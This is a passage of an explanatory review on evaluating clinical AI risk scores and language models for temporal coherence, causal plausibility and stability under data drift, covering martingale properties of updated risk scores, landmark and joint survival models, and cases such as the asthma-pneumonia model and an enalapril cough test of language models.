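# Temporal coherence, causal plausibility and stability under drift as checks on clinical AI outputs

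## What the three checks ask of a clinical AI system

A clinical AI system is software that turns patient data into something a clinician may act on, such as the chance of sepsis in the next few hours, a suspicious area on a mammogram, or a written answer to a question about the patient's record. Developers usually judge such a system on a test set, a fixed collection of past cases with known outcomes. High accuracy on a test set does not establish that successive outputs for one patient are consistent with each other, that they are consistent with the order of cause and effect, or that they remain reliable when conditions at the hospital change, so each of these needs a separate check.

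### The systems concerned

The checks matter most for risk scores that software recomputes during a hospital stay, because each score may be defensible on its own while the series makes no sense. A risk score is a model's estimate, usually between 0 and 1, of the chance that a stated event happens to a patient within a stated time. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the US records company Epic Systems, scores the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on a scale of 0 to 100. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated its second version in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. That version produces a new score every 15 minutes, and 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025. At the University of Michigan, the median patient received 93 scores.

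Image classifiers usually assess one examination at a time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the PRAIM study, in which 463,094 women attended breast screening in Germany. Radiologists who chose to use the AI system found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. Such a classifier produces no overnight series of scores to check for coherence, so the main concern is how it behaves as scanners and populations change.

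Language models are the newest group. *EHR-MCP* (2025) describes a trial in which GPT-4.1 searched a Tokyo hospital's records database for information on eight patients. The model was nearly perfect on simple tasks but had trouble with complex ones. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that several open models answered accurately, and adds that readiness for clinical use also depends on a model giving the same answer when a clinician rewords a question.

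### What accuracy on a test set measures

Discrimination is how well a model's scores rank patients who have the event above those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC equals the probability that a random patient with the event has a higher score than a random patient without it, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts followed by the event. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 ward patients and two models.

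| Score, model A | Score, model B | Patients | Patients with the event | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 700 | 35 | 5% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 0.35 | 0.175 | 100 | 35 | 35% |

Model A is calibrated, because each score matches the observed rate. Model B halves every score, which understates everyone's risk but keeps the patients in the same order, so both models have an AUROC of 0.73. If model A triggers an alert at 0.30, it flags 100 patients, of whom 35 have the event. Its positive predictive value is then 35%, and it misses 75 of the 110 events. Lowering the alert threshold to 0.20 catches 75 events but reduces the positive predictive value to 25%.

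When an event is rare, a model can discriminate well and still have a low positive predictive value. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second Epic model on 31,951 hospitalisations, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.86, but only 14.5% of flagged hospitalisations went on to involve sepsis, or about six false alerts for each true one.

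Those figures use one score per hospitalisation. The researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. A score that swung up and down all night therefore counts the same as one that climbed steadily to the same peak. When Tuttle and colleagues instead tested the scores hour by hour against the following eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Their study is a preprint from one regional health system, which ran the model without local tuning. Wong and colleagues, whose four health systems had all tuned it, found a smaller gap, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 per hospital encounter and 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction over a 12-hour horizon. The size of the gap depends on such choices, but in both studies the commonly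 quoted per-hospitalisation figure is higher.

A test set also comes from particular hospitals at a particular time. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its model, while *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 from outside evaluations.

### The three checks

**Temporal coherence** means that successive outputs agree with one another, with the order of events and with the evidence that arrived between them. In *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that the language model Qwen3-32B ranked patients by their risk of dangerously high potassium better than XGBoost, a standard tree-based method (AUROC 0.72 against 0.62). But its scores changed several hundred times as fast as XGBoost's over intervals of up to ten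 minutes, and the clinical experts they consulted considered abrupt swings implausible over such a short time.

**Causal plausibility** means that an output fits the order of cause and effect and what is known about disease and treatment. An answer that attributes a rash to an antibiotic fails this check if a nurse charted the rash the day before the first dose. Failures in risk scores can be harder to see. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of an early Epic Sepsis Model. The model's AUROC was 0.62 over all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47 when the predictions made after the first evidence of treatment planning were excluded. The model apparently ranked patients partly by what their clinicians already suspected.

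A search for data leakage, the use of information from after the moment of prediction, would not catch this, because the clinicians' orders were already in the record at the time. The drop does not measure how much the model relied on those orders, because cutting off later predictions also changes which patients and events remain, as Yang and colleagues point out. Sepsis models also do not all share the fault to the same degree. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the second version's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03.

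**Stability under drift and input perturbation** means that outputs remain reliable when the data or the hospital changes, and respond as they should when someone deliberately edits an input. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast-screening system whose recall rate tripled after a software update to the mammography equipment, even though nobody had altered the model.

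Deliberately editing the input can reveal the opposite fault, an output that doesn't change when it should. *CLIR-Bench* (2026), a test of question answering over clinical time series, altered the measurements that determined the correct answer. The models changed their answers less than 1.2% of the time.

Research on the three checks has developed in separate literatures on monitoring business processes, evaluating prediction models built on hospital records, and studying how machine-learning systems age. No agreed standard appears to combine the checks, though the evidence for this is partial. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) found no single instrument that scores accuracy, reasoning, handling of time and safety together over long hospital records, but its comparison was not exhaustive and covered only language models. *Before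 the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) describes the EU AI Act and the US NIST risk framework as setting out principles and leaving the engineering detail open.

### Coherence and stability are different things

Temporal stability measures how little an output changes over a short time, whether or not the change is justified. *Temporal Stability in Predictive Process Monitoring* (Teinemaa, Dumas and colleagues, 2017) defines it as one minus the average absolute difference between successive scores, averaging first within each case and then across cases. If a patient's scores are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.35, the average difference is 0.075 and the stability is 0.925.

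A constant score has a stability of exactly 1. A model that gave all 1,000 patients in the table a score of 0.11 from admission to discharge would be perfectly stable, and its average prediction would be right because 110 of them have the event. But it would be useless because its AUROC would be 0.5, which is no better than chance at ranking patients by risk.

Teinemaa and colleagues considered penalising only movements away from the true outcome, but decided against it. Under that rule, a model that correctly starts at 1 and slips to 0.99 would look less stable than one that starts at 0 and climbs in large jumps. Their measure therefore ignores direction, so a steady improvement is penalised as much as aimless fluctuation of the same size. Keoliya and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation: their own measure doesn't account for real changes in the patient's condition.

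Judging coherence requires checking what new patient data arrived between two outputs. A score that jumps after an alarming lactate result can be coherent, even though it is unstable. If the score stays stable because the model doesn't take the result into account, it can be incoherent. A low stability figure is therefore a reason to check the patient's record, but does not by itself show that the model is wrong.

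### Three ways the data can change

Let x stand for the inputs to a model and y for the outcome. P(x) is the distribution of the inputs, P(y) is the prevalence of the outcome, and P(y|x) is the chance of the outcome given particular inputs.

*Data drift* is a change over time in P(x). *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines a pure form in which P(y|x) stays fixed. For example, if a ward starts to admit younger patients, a patient with given findings has the same risk as before, but the number of alerts can still change a great deal because more or fewer patients now lie above the threshold. Rotalinti and colleagues also class the mammography update as a change in P(x), but that case is less pure because the same breast now produces different pixel values, and the relation between pixels and cancer may have changed too.

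*Outcome-prevalence change* is a change in P(y), for instance when an outbreak doubles a hospital's sepsis rate from 10% to 20%. If septic and non-septic patients each look the same as before, then by Bayes' rule every patient's odds of sepsis are multiplied by 2.25. A patient whom the old model correctly scored at 0.20 should now score 0.36.

*Concept drift* is a change over time in P(y|x). For example, when a hospital adopts a new HbA1c threshold for diagnosing diabetes, the same blood result can lead to a different diagnosis.

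The categories overlap. The outbreak changed P(y|x) as well as P(y), which is why the old score became wrong. Rotalinti and colleagues note that COVID-19 vaccination changed both the prevalence of the disease and the relation between infection and death. They also warn that a fall in accuracy does not identify concept drift, because the other changes can cause the same fall. Accuracy measures may not fall together. Guan and colleagues cite a nine-year study of kidney-injury models in which discrimination held while calibration worsened. Similarly, model B in the table ranks patients well but misstates their risk.

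Authors use different terms. Guan and colleagues refer to covariate, label and concept shift, while Rotalinti and colleagues classify concept drift as "model drift" and include in it a manufacturer's change of alert threshold.

### A score that rises overnight

A patient on a general ward has a risk score of 0.20 in the evening and 0.35 the next morning. If the model is calibrated like model A, one in five patients with the first score have the event, compared with more than one in three with the second. The increase triggers an alert set at 0.30, but it could have several explanations.

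The patient may be sicker, in which case the rise is what the model is for.

A measurement may be noisy because someone counted the breathing rate in a hurry or a blood test came back a little high by chance. Sparse data also cause trouble. Epic recommends withholding scores in the first hour if there is no blood count, because its own tests found these early scores highly variable. A change of 0.15 can be judged against the repeatability coefficient, which is the difference that two measurements of an unchanged patient should stay within 95% of the time.

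A frozen model, one with fixed parameters and thresholds, normally returns the same score for the same inputs, but a language model that samples its words may not. Retraining can also change scores by chance. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained each of their models 100 times. On simulated data with 5,000 training cases, average accuracy was 74.0% to 74.1% for every type of model, yet neural networks gave the same patient noticeably different risk estimates from one retraining to the next. Changing only the random seed could move a patient's score about as much as using a new training sample.

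The model may have been updated recently. Epic replaced the logistic regression in its first sepsis model with a set of decision trees that hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong and colleagues found that the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a score may not keep its meaning after an update or local tuning. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that makers of mammography systems also update them regularly. With hosted language models, an outsider may be unable to tell an update from randomness. In a study cited by Guan and colleagues, GPT-4 gave a different answer to 25.5% of radiology examination questions when researchers repeated them months later.

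The data feed may have changed, for example because a laboratory installed a new analyser overnight or an interface began sending a value in different units. Such a change cannot be identified from one patient's score, but drift detectors can sometimes identify it by comparing the inputs of many patients across periods.

Some of the explanations are easy to test. Running the morning's record through the same frozen model again would expose randomness, and running it through the previous version would expose the effect of an update. A fresh set of vital signs would help show whether noise was responsible, and the scores of other patients on the ward would help show whether the data feed was. Separating the effect of illness from that of measurement is harder because staff measure a patient more often when they are worried, so extra data and illness tend to appear together.

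## The probability theory of a risk score that is updated over time

Probability theory limits how a series of correct risk scores can move across many patients, and the limits are the same for every disease and every type of model. Two scores for one patient, such as 0.20 in the evening and 0.35 the next morning, cannot show whether the score was updated correctly after the night's events.

### Why the expected next score equals the present score

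Take one fixed event, such as death before discharge, and let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let H1 be everything in the patient's record at the time of the first score, and H2 everything in it at the time of the second.

1. The correct first score, p1, is the chance of the event given H1. Because y is either 0 or 1, this chance equals the average of y among patients with that record, so p1 = E[y | H1]. In the same way, p2 = E[y | H2].
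2. Information accumulates, so H2 contains everything in H1 plus whatever arrived in between.
3. By the law of iterated expectations, averaging in two stages gives the same answer as averaging once. Averaging y within each possible version of H2, and then averaging the results over all the versions that could follow H1, gives the average of y given H1. In symbols, E[E[y | H2] | H1] = E[y | H1].
4. The inner average is p2 and the right-hand side is p1, so E[p2 | H1] = p1.

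Statisticians call a series with this property a martingale. Individual scores can still change a great deal. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a score of 0.20 and all are given a lactate test. The result is high in 250 patients, whose score rises to 0.50, and normal in 750, whose score falls to 0.10. Every score has changed, but the average is still 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.20. If the new scores averaged 0.26, either they would be too high or the original 0.20 would have been too low.

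The martingale property requires scores that are calibrated given the whole record so far, or at least given all the earlier scores. Ordinary calibration is not enough. Suppose the model uses only the latest hour of data, so that an hour later the lactate result has dropped out of its input and all 1,000 patients return to 0.20. The scores pass a calibration check at that hour, because 200 of the 1,000 do go on to have the event. But the direction of each change was predictable from the earlier scores, since every patient at 0.50 was bound to fall and every patient at 0.10 was bound to rise.

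### A budget for movement

The martingale property also determines how much correct scores should move on average. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a series of probabilities. For two successive scores, E[(p2 − p1)²] = E[p2²] − E[p1²], because the martingale property makes E[p1 × p2] equal to E[p1²]. Adding up the changes over a whole stay cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the average squared final value minus p0², where p0 is the first score. The final value is the outcome y (0 or 1), so its square equals y, which has an average of p0. The expected total movement is therefore p0 − p0², or p0(1 − p0).

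For patients who start at 0.10, the squared changes in the score, including the final step to the outcome, should sum to 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 on average. Twelve swings between 0.10 and 0.30 sum to 12 × 0.20² = 0.48, more than five times as much, even before the final step. If patients who start at 0.10 typically have scores like this, the model is wrong.

The budget is an average over patients, and a correct model will exceed it for some of them. Suppose no useful information arrives before the outcome. A score that starts at 0.10 then either jumps to 1, a movement of 0.81, or drops to 0, a movement of 0.01. One patient in ten has the event, so the average movement is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. For the patients who have the event, the movement is nine times the budget.

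Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a correct series starting at 0.10 has at most a 5% chance of having squared changes that add up to more than 1.64. The total for the patient with twelve swings is well below that, so one such record cannot show that the model is wrong. The limit is conservative, but it does not apply to a patient chosen because the scores looked erratic. There is no useful lower limit for a single patient. If a score starts at 0.10 and falls by 0.001 in each of 100 uneventful hours, its squared changes add up to only 0.0001, which is reasonable if the danger passes with time.

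A test on many patients is much more powerful, and it can be run before every outcome is known. In general, expected movement equals the expected fall in p(1 − p), which Augenblick and Rabin call uncertainty. In the lactate example, uncertainty falls by 0.03, from 0.16 to an average of 0.13, and the average squared change is also 0.03. When Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found about 20% too much movement. An algorithm that updates the chance of winning during baseball games showed slightly too little, so a carefully built algorithm can come close to the expected amount without matching it exactly.

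The test detects only a tendency of scores to drift towards or away from 0.5, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. It also misses any error in a change that starts at exactly 0.5. A more direct check is to group patients by their current score and compare that score with the group's average next score.

A correct model gives little weight to noisy measurements, such as a breathing rate that staff often miscount, so they do not justify excess movement in its score. Random error in the score itself, however, breaks the martingale property, because a score that is too high by chance will probably fall. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 add an average of 0.005 to each squared change, or 0.12 over 24 hourly changes, which alone exceeds the budget of a patient who starts at 0.10.

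The result also depends on squaring the changes. Augenblick and Rabin point out that the sum of absolute changes has no comparable limit, because a correct series can take any number of tiny steps. The stability measure of Teinemaa and colleagues averages absolute changes, so this theory doesn't give the score that a correct model should get on it.

### Why the rule fails for a rolling target

Many hospital scores do not forecast one fixed event. Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, used intensive-care records to build models for both fixed and moving targets. One model predicted death during the rest of the admission. However often it runs, it forecasts the same event, death before discharge, so the martingale property applies. The other predicted a low potassium result within the next 12 hours. An hour later, that window has moved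 forward by an hour, so the model is forecasting a different event.

Suppose that a patient has a 1% chance of an event in each hour, whatever has happened so far. The risk within 24 hours is 1 − 0.99²⁴ = 0.21. After 12 hours without the event, the risk of having it by the original deadline has fallen to 0.11. About 11% of patients have had the event in those 12 hours and count as 1, so the average over everyone is 0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.11, which is still 0.21. A rolling 24-hour score stays at 0.21 for every patient who has not had the event, so the average over everyone rises to 0.30 even though every rolling score is correct.

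A risk score for a rolling target also has no limit on its total movement, because the target has no final outcome. The 24-hour risk of dangerously high potassium in a dialysis patient may rise before each session and fall after it. If the correct risk alternates between 0.10 and 0.30, the model should produce twelve swings, and the total movement keeps growing for as long as the patient stays in hospital.

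The martingale property holds again if the deadline stays fixed and the horizon shrinks. A 24-hour forecast at 8 a.m., a 23-hour forecast at 9 a.m. and a 22-hour forecast at 10 a.m. all concern the same event. However, many systems output a forecast for only one horizon. In *Temporal Label Smoothing for Early Event Prediction* (2022), Yèche, Pace and colleagues compared ways of training models that predict organ failure or death in intensive care. The standard method treats each time point as a separate yes-or-no question and does not make forecasts for the same deadline agree. Another method enforces that agreement directly by training each prediction towards later predictions, but Yèche and colleagues found it unstable on long patient records.

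### Coherence across horizons

Forecasts that a system makes at the same moment for different horizons must also fit together. Anyone who has an event within 24 hours has also had it within 48 hours, so the 48-hour risk cannot be lower than the 24-hour risk. If R24 and R48 are the two risks and c is the risk on the second day for a patient who gets through the first without the event, then

R48 = R24 + (1 − R24) × c.

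A patient with a 24-hour risk of 0.10, and a second-day risk of 0.05 if no event occurs on the first day, has a 48-hour risk of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145. Solving this formula for the second-day risk gives the value implied by a pair of 24-hour and 48-hour scores.

| 24-hour risk | 48-hour risk | Implied risk on the second day | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.145 | 0.05 | Coherent |
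| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | Coherent only if the second day carries no risk |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Possible, but needs a reason, such as an operation tomorrow |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.02 | Impossible |

An impossible pair can arise even when each model is calibrated on its own. Suppose a hospital runs separate models for the two horizons and only the 24-hour model uses lactate. A patient with a high lactate might have a 24-hour risk of 0.40 and a 48-hour risk of 0.15. The 48-hour figure may be right on average for patients with the same heart rate and blood pressure, but the model that produced it did not use the lactate result already in the record.

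A model can rule out such pairs by estimating the hazard, which is the chance of the event in each hour or day given that it has not happened yet. The chance of avoiding the event up to any horizon is the product of the chances of avoiding it in each period. Here it is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, which again gives a 48-hour risk of 0.145. Each further period multiplies the chance of avoiding the event by a number no greater than 1, so the risk cannot fall as the horizon lengthens.

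The second-day risk also provides a way to check a rolling score. If patients have an implied second-day risk of 0.05 today, those who are still free of the event tomorrow should have an average 24-hour score of 0.05. If their average is 0.12, the two days' forecasts contradict each other. The comparison must include patients who went home in the meantime. They are usually healthier, so leaving them out would raise tomorrow's average even if every score were correct.

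### Joint models and landmark models

Statisticians studied this kind of consistency long before hospitals began using machine-learning scores. In *A Framework for Consistent Prediction Rules Based on Markers* (1991, published in *Biometrika* in 1993), Nielsen and Jewell studied forecasts based on a marker, a measurement that changes within a patient and carries information about future risk. They set out a consistency condition and showed that some then-recent methods for filling in marker values failed it. *Individual dynamic predictions using landmarking and joint modelling* (Ferrer, Putter and Proust-Lima, 2017) describes the condition as requiring a link between the hazard and the marker's development at all times.

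Today's forecast of Thursday's hazard must equal the average hazard that patients will have on Thursday. Suppose a patient's marker is normal today. Of similar patients who reach Thursday without the event, 20% will have a high marker and a hazard of 5% a day, and the other 80% will have a normal marker and a hazard of 1% a day. The correct forecast for Thursday is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%. A model that holds the marker at normal gives 1%, and its forecasts will tend to rise as Thursday approaches.

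A **joint model** meets the condition by describing the marker and the event together. In the usual version, one part gives each patient a marker curve, and the other makes the hazard depend on the height or slope of that curve. Ferrer and colleagues used prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker, to predict the return of prostate cancer after radiotherapy. *Dynamic Predictions with Time-Dependent Covariates in Survival Analysis* (Rizopoulos, Murawska and colleagues, 2013) explains how to update such a forecast. The computer samples many marker curves that fit the patient's measurements and survival to date, calculates the chance of surviving to a later date under each curve, and averages the results. Every forecast comes from the same probability distribution, so forecasts for different times and horizons are consistent with one another.

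A **landmark model** is simpler. At a chosen time, called the landmark, the statistician fits a standard survival model to the latest marker values of all patients still at risk. At the next landmark, the statistician fits a new model to the patients who remain. Ferrer and colleagues' landmark models have different parameters for every pair of landmark and horizon, and no constraint links one set to another.

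Separate fits can therefore contradict each other even at a single moment. Suppose that the 24-hour fit gives a patient with an average marker a cumulative hazard of 0.02, which is multiplied by 2.72 for each unit of the marker above average. In the 48-hour fit, the hazard for an average marker is 0.05 and the multiplier is only 1.65, because today's marker is less informative about the more distant future. The risk is 1 − exp(−cumulative hazard), so for a patient three units above average, the fits give a 24-hour risk of 33% and a 48-hour risk of 20%.

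Contradictions between landmarks can arise even when the disease process never changes. In *Understanding Landmarking and Its Relation with Time-Dependent Cox Regression*, Putter and van Houwelingen (2016) simulated patients whose current treatment response affected their risk of death with a fixed coefficient of 1. Landmark fits gave an average coefficient of about 0.50, because some patients without a response at the landmark developed one later. A landmark model measures how well today's value predicts the future, so the lower coefficient is not in itself an error. But the standard fit treats a fading effect as constant, so its estimate depends on how long researchers follow the patients. When the simulated follow-up ended earlier for some patients, the average coefficient rose from 0.56 at the second year to 0.81 at the tenth, although the true coefficient was still 1.

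Joint models achieve consistency by making stronger assumptions. Bagkavos, Isakson and colleagues (2025), in *Super-efficient estimation of future conditional hazards based on time-homogeneous high-quality marker information*, consider joint models likely to give consistent predictions, but note that the models' simplifying assumptions greatly restrict how the marker and the event can be related. They propose a more flexible method but work out its mathematics only for a single marker. A hospital score with dozens of inputs would need a model of how all of them change over time.

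Rizopoulos and colleagues note that landmark models assume the timing of measurements is unrelated to the marker and to survival. This assumption fits hospital practice poorly because doctors recall a patient sooner when a result looks worse. A joint model is more realistic because it allows the timing to depend on earlier results.

Consistency does not guarantee better predictions. *Landmarking 2.0* (Putter and van Houwelingen, 2021) summarises simulations in which landmark models were less efficient than correctly specified joint models but sometimes did better when the joint model described the marker wrongly. *A comparison of two approaches to dynamic prediction* (2023) also reports that neither approach was always more accurate. A hospital might therefore reasonably choose a landmark model for its accuracy, but should then check whether successive forecasts contradict each other by enough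 to affect care.

### What a violation proves

Suppose many patients' scores have just risen to 0.20, and their next scores average 0.16. If both sets of scores predict the same fixed event and the difference is too large to be chance, they cannot both be correct given the record. At least one set is miscalibrated for these patients or doesn't reflect information that was available, such as the recent rise. We need the patients' outcomes to tell which set is wrong. If 20% of the patients have the event, the later scores were too low.

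Passing the check proves much less than failing it. Model B in the earlier table halves every correct risk. If the correct risks form a martingale, so do the halved ones, and comparing successive scores will not reveal the error. The error appears only when the outcome is included as the final value in the sequence, because patients with a score of 0.10 have the event 20% of the time.

Even a check that includes the outcome can pass a useless model, such as the earlier one that gives every patient 0.11. Its scores move only when the outcome is known, going to 1 for 11% of patients and to 0 for the rest. That movement averages 0.11 × 0.89² + 0.89 × 0.11² = 0.098, which equals the budget of 0.11 × 0.89.

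Passing these tests also doesn't show that a score makes causal sense. A sepsis model that relies on clinicians' suspicions, as the early Epic model apparently did, can still be calibrated and stay within its budget, because the orders doctors place when they suspect sepsis predict it.

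## What makes a clinical output causally plausible

An output can be wrong about causes in several ways, some much easier to detect than others. A timestamp can refute the claim that an antibiotic caused a rash by showing that the rash came first. The claim that antibiotics would halve a patient's risk is a prediction, and supporting it usually takes a trial or a careful comparison of treated and untreated patients. The table lists four requirements, from easiest to hardest to check.

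| Demand | An output that fails it | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Causes precede effects | A drug caused a cough that began before the first dose | The times at which the cough and the treatment began |
| The direction of an effect agrees with medical knowledge | Asthma makes death from pneumonia less likely | Knowledge of the disease and its treatment |
| A prediction does not rest on a by-product of care | A high pneumonia score because the X-ray came from a portable scanner | Knowledge of how staff produced the data |
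| A claim about treatment holds when someone intervenes | Intensive care would raise a patient's risk, because patients in intensive care die more often | A randomised trial, or data on everything that affects both treatment and outcome |

Not every output has to meet all four. For example, a score used only to decide whose record a nurse reads first implies nothing about treatment.

### Prediction and intervention

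The chance of an outcome given a patient's record, P(y|x), reflects the care such patients receive. P(y|do(a)) is the chance of the outcome if everyone received an intervention a, such as intensive care, regardless of what their doctors would have chosen.

A treatment can be associated with a higher death rate even when it lowers the risk of death. Suppose that 1,000 patients have pneumonia, 500 severe cases and 500 mild ones, and that intensive care halves the risk of death, from 40% to 20% in severe cases and from 4% to 2% in mild ones. Doctors send 400 of the severe cases and 100 of the mild ones to intensive care. Of those 500 patients, 82 die, or 16.4%. Of the 500 who stay on the ward, 56 die, or 11.2%.

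P(death | intensive care) is higher than P(death | ward) because the sicker patients went to intensive care. But if all 1,000 patients had gone there, the death rate would have been 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%, compared with 22% if all had stayed on the ward.

A model trained on these records would correctly give the intensive-care patients a higher score. But anyone who changed "ward" to "intensive care" in a patient's record and looked at the new score would wrongly conclude that intensive care is dangerous. The correct calculation is possible here only because the records include severity and only severity affects both the doctors' choice and the risk of death. Real records rarely guarantee either condition.

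A risk score also reflects the treatments that similar patients received. Yang and colleagues point out that it averages over the outcomes of different treatments, so it is not a patient's risk without treatment.

### Causes before effects

Peter Farag, an internal medicine doctor, used a single case to test whether language models check that a cause came before its effect. Polevikov (2026) describes the results in *The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs*, a post on the website of HLTH, a healthcare conference company.

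In the case, a woman with asthma and recent weight gain started coughing two months ago. At a regular check-up, she forgets to mention the cough, and her doctor diagnoses high blood pressure and prescribes enalapril. The model is prompted to act as a lung specialist, find the trigger of the cough, and ask questions until it is confident. Enalapril is an ACE inhibitor, a type of drug well known for causing a dry cough, but her cough started before she took it.

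Farag tested eight models in September 2025. All of them attributed the cough to enalapril, and none asked a question. Some gave the same answer even when he told them to write out a timeline. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the cough had begun before the first dose, but still attributed it to the drug. Some models advised stopping enalapril, which would have left the patient's blood pressure untreated and the cause of the cough unknown.

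In March 2026 he repeated the test on 13 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was always right, 11 models were always wrong, and Grok 4.20, which has several copies of itself debate the answer, was sometimes right. Farag ran Grok 40 times, and Polevikov gives a success rate of 97.5% for debates that lasted more than 33 seconds and 2.5% for shorter ones. The post does not include the number of runs in each group, so these figures are hard to interpret.

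This is weak evidence about how often such errors happen. It comes from one tester and one case in an informal post, and Polevikov gives the number of runs only for Grok. He also did not test a version of the case in which the enalapril came first, so a model that never suspected enalapril would have passed. The official answer is silent reflux, in which stomach contents irritate the throat without causing heartburn. The prompt alone does not establish this, since the patient also has asthma, another common cause of coughing. Still, most of the models chose enalapril, which is wrong however the prompt is read.

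The order of events is often hard to tell from a hospital record. Yang and colleagues note that staff may collect a sample hours before anyone can see the result, and that creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, can lag behind the actual loss of function by hours or days. Suppose a patient starts a new drug on Tuesday morning and has a high creatinine that evening. The drug has the earlier timestamp, but the kidneys may have begun to fail on Monday. A check on the order of events therefore needs estimates of when each problem began, and sometimes the record doesn't contain enough information to determine the order.

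Passing the check does not prove much, because many things happen to a patient before any given symptom. It also has to be clear whether the claim is that a drug started a symptom or made it worse, because enalapril could not have started this woman's cough but could have worsened it.

### The direction of an effect

In the best-known example of a model with an effect in the wrong direction, a US research project in the mid-1990s trained models to predict death from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system, which produced rules that people could read, linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients.

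Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. A hospital that used a model's low-risk prediction to send them home would have withheld the care that made their risk low.

The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients and chose logistic regression. The regression model had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing a single number. They also knew of ways to correct the networks for asthma, but they worried because they couldn't see what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned.

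Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. They used a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, plus terms for a few pairs of inputs, so that a doctor can inspect every part. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression, so using a readable model did not reduce accuracy on these data. It too gave asthmatic patients a lower risk, and did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

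*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) disputes the usual account of this case. The original model estimated how likely a patient was to survive with usual hospital care, but the hospitals wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. The original researchers had openly stated their assumption that the two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients, but it was false for patients with asthma. On this account, what the model had learned was true, and the mistake was to treat an estimate of P(y|x) as an estimate of P(y|x, do(send home)).

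Lasko and colleagues therefore criticise correcting the asthma term by hand, which leaves the model predicting the wrong quantity. The data also do not supply the correct value for that term. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit that gives asthmatic patients average risk, and calls it conservative because one might argue that their risk should be higher. Deleting the asthma field and retraining might not work either, since the dataset also records wheezing and chronic lung disease, which could carry part of the same signal.

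*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding another feature that is highly correlated with asthma and retraining the model, after which asthma by itself would probably raise the predicted risk. If the added feature were the intensity of treatment, the model could separate the effect of asthma from the effect of the care that asthmatic patients receive. But to decide whether to send someone home, a doctor would have to set the treatment to "none", which turns the prediction into a claim about an intervention. That claim would be valid only if the record contained everything that influenced both treatment and survival.

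An effect in the wrong direction is a good reason to investigate how patients were treated, even when the model is accurate. An effect in the expected direction is less informative, because its size may still be wrong. If intensive care had lowered the asthmatic patients' risk only partway towards the average, the model would have shown asthma as slightly harmful. Nobody would have questioned that, even though it still understated the danger of sending those patients home.

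### By-products of care in chest X-rays

Image classifiers can also pick up facts about the hospital rather than the patient. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested the networks on new images from both places and from a hospital network in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

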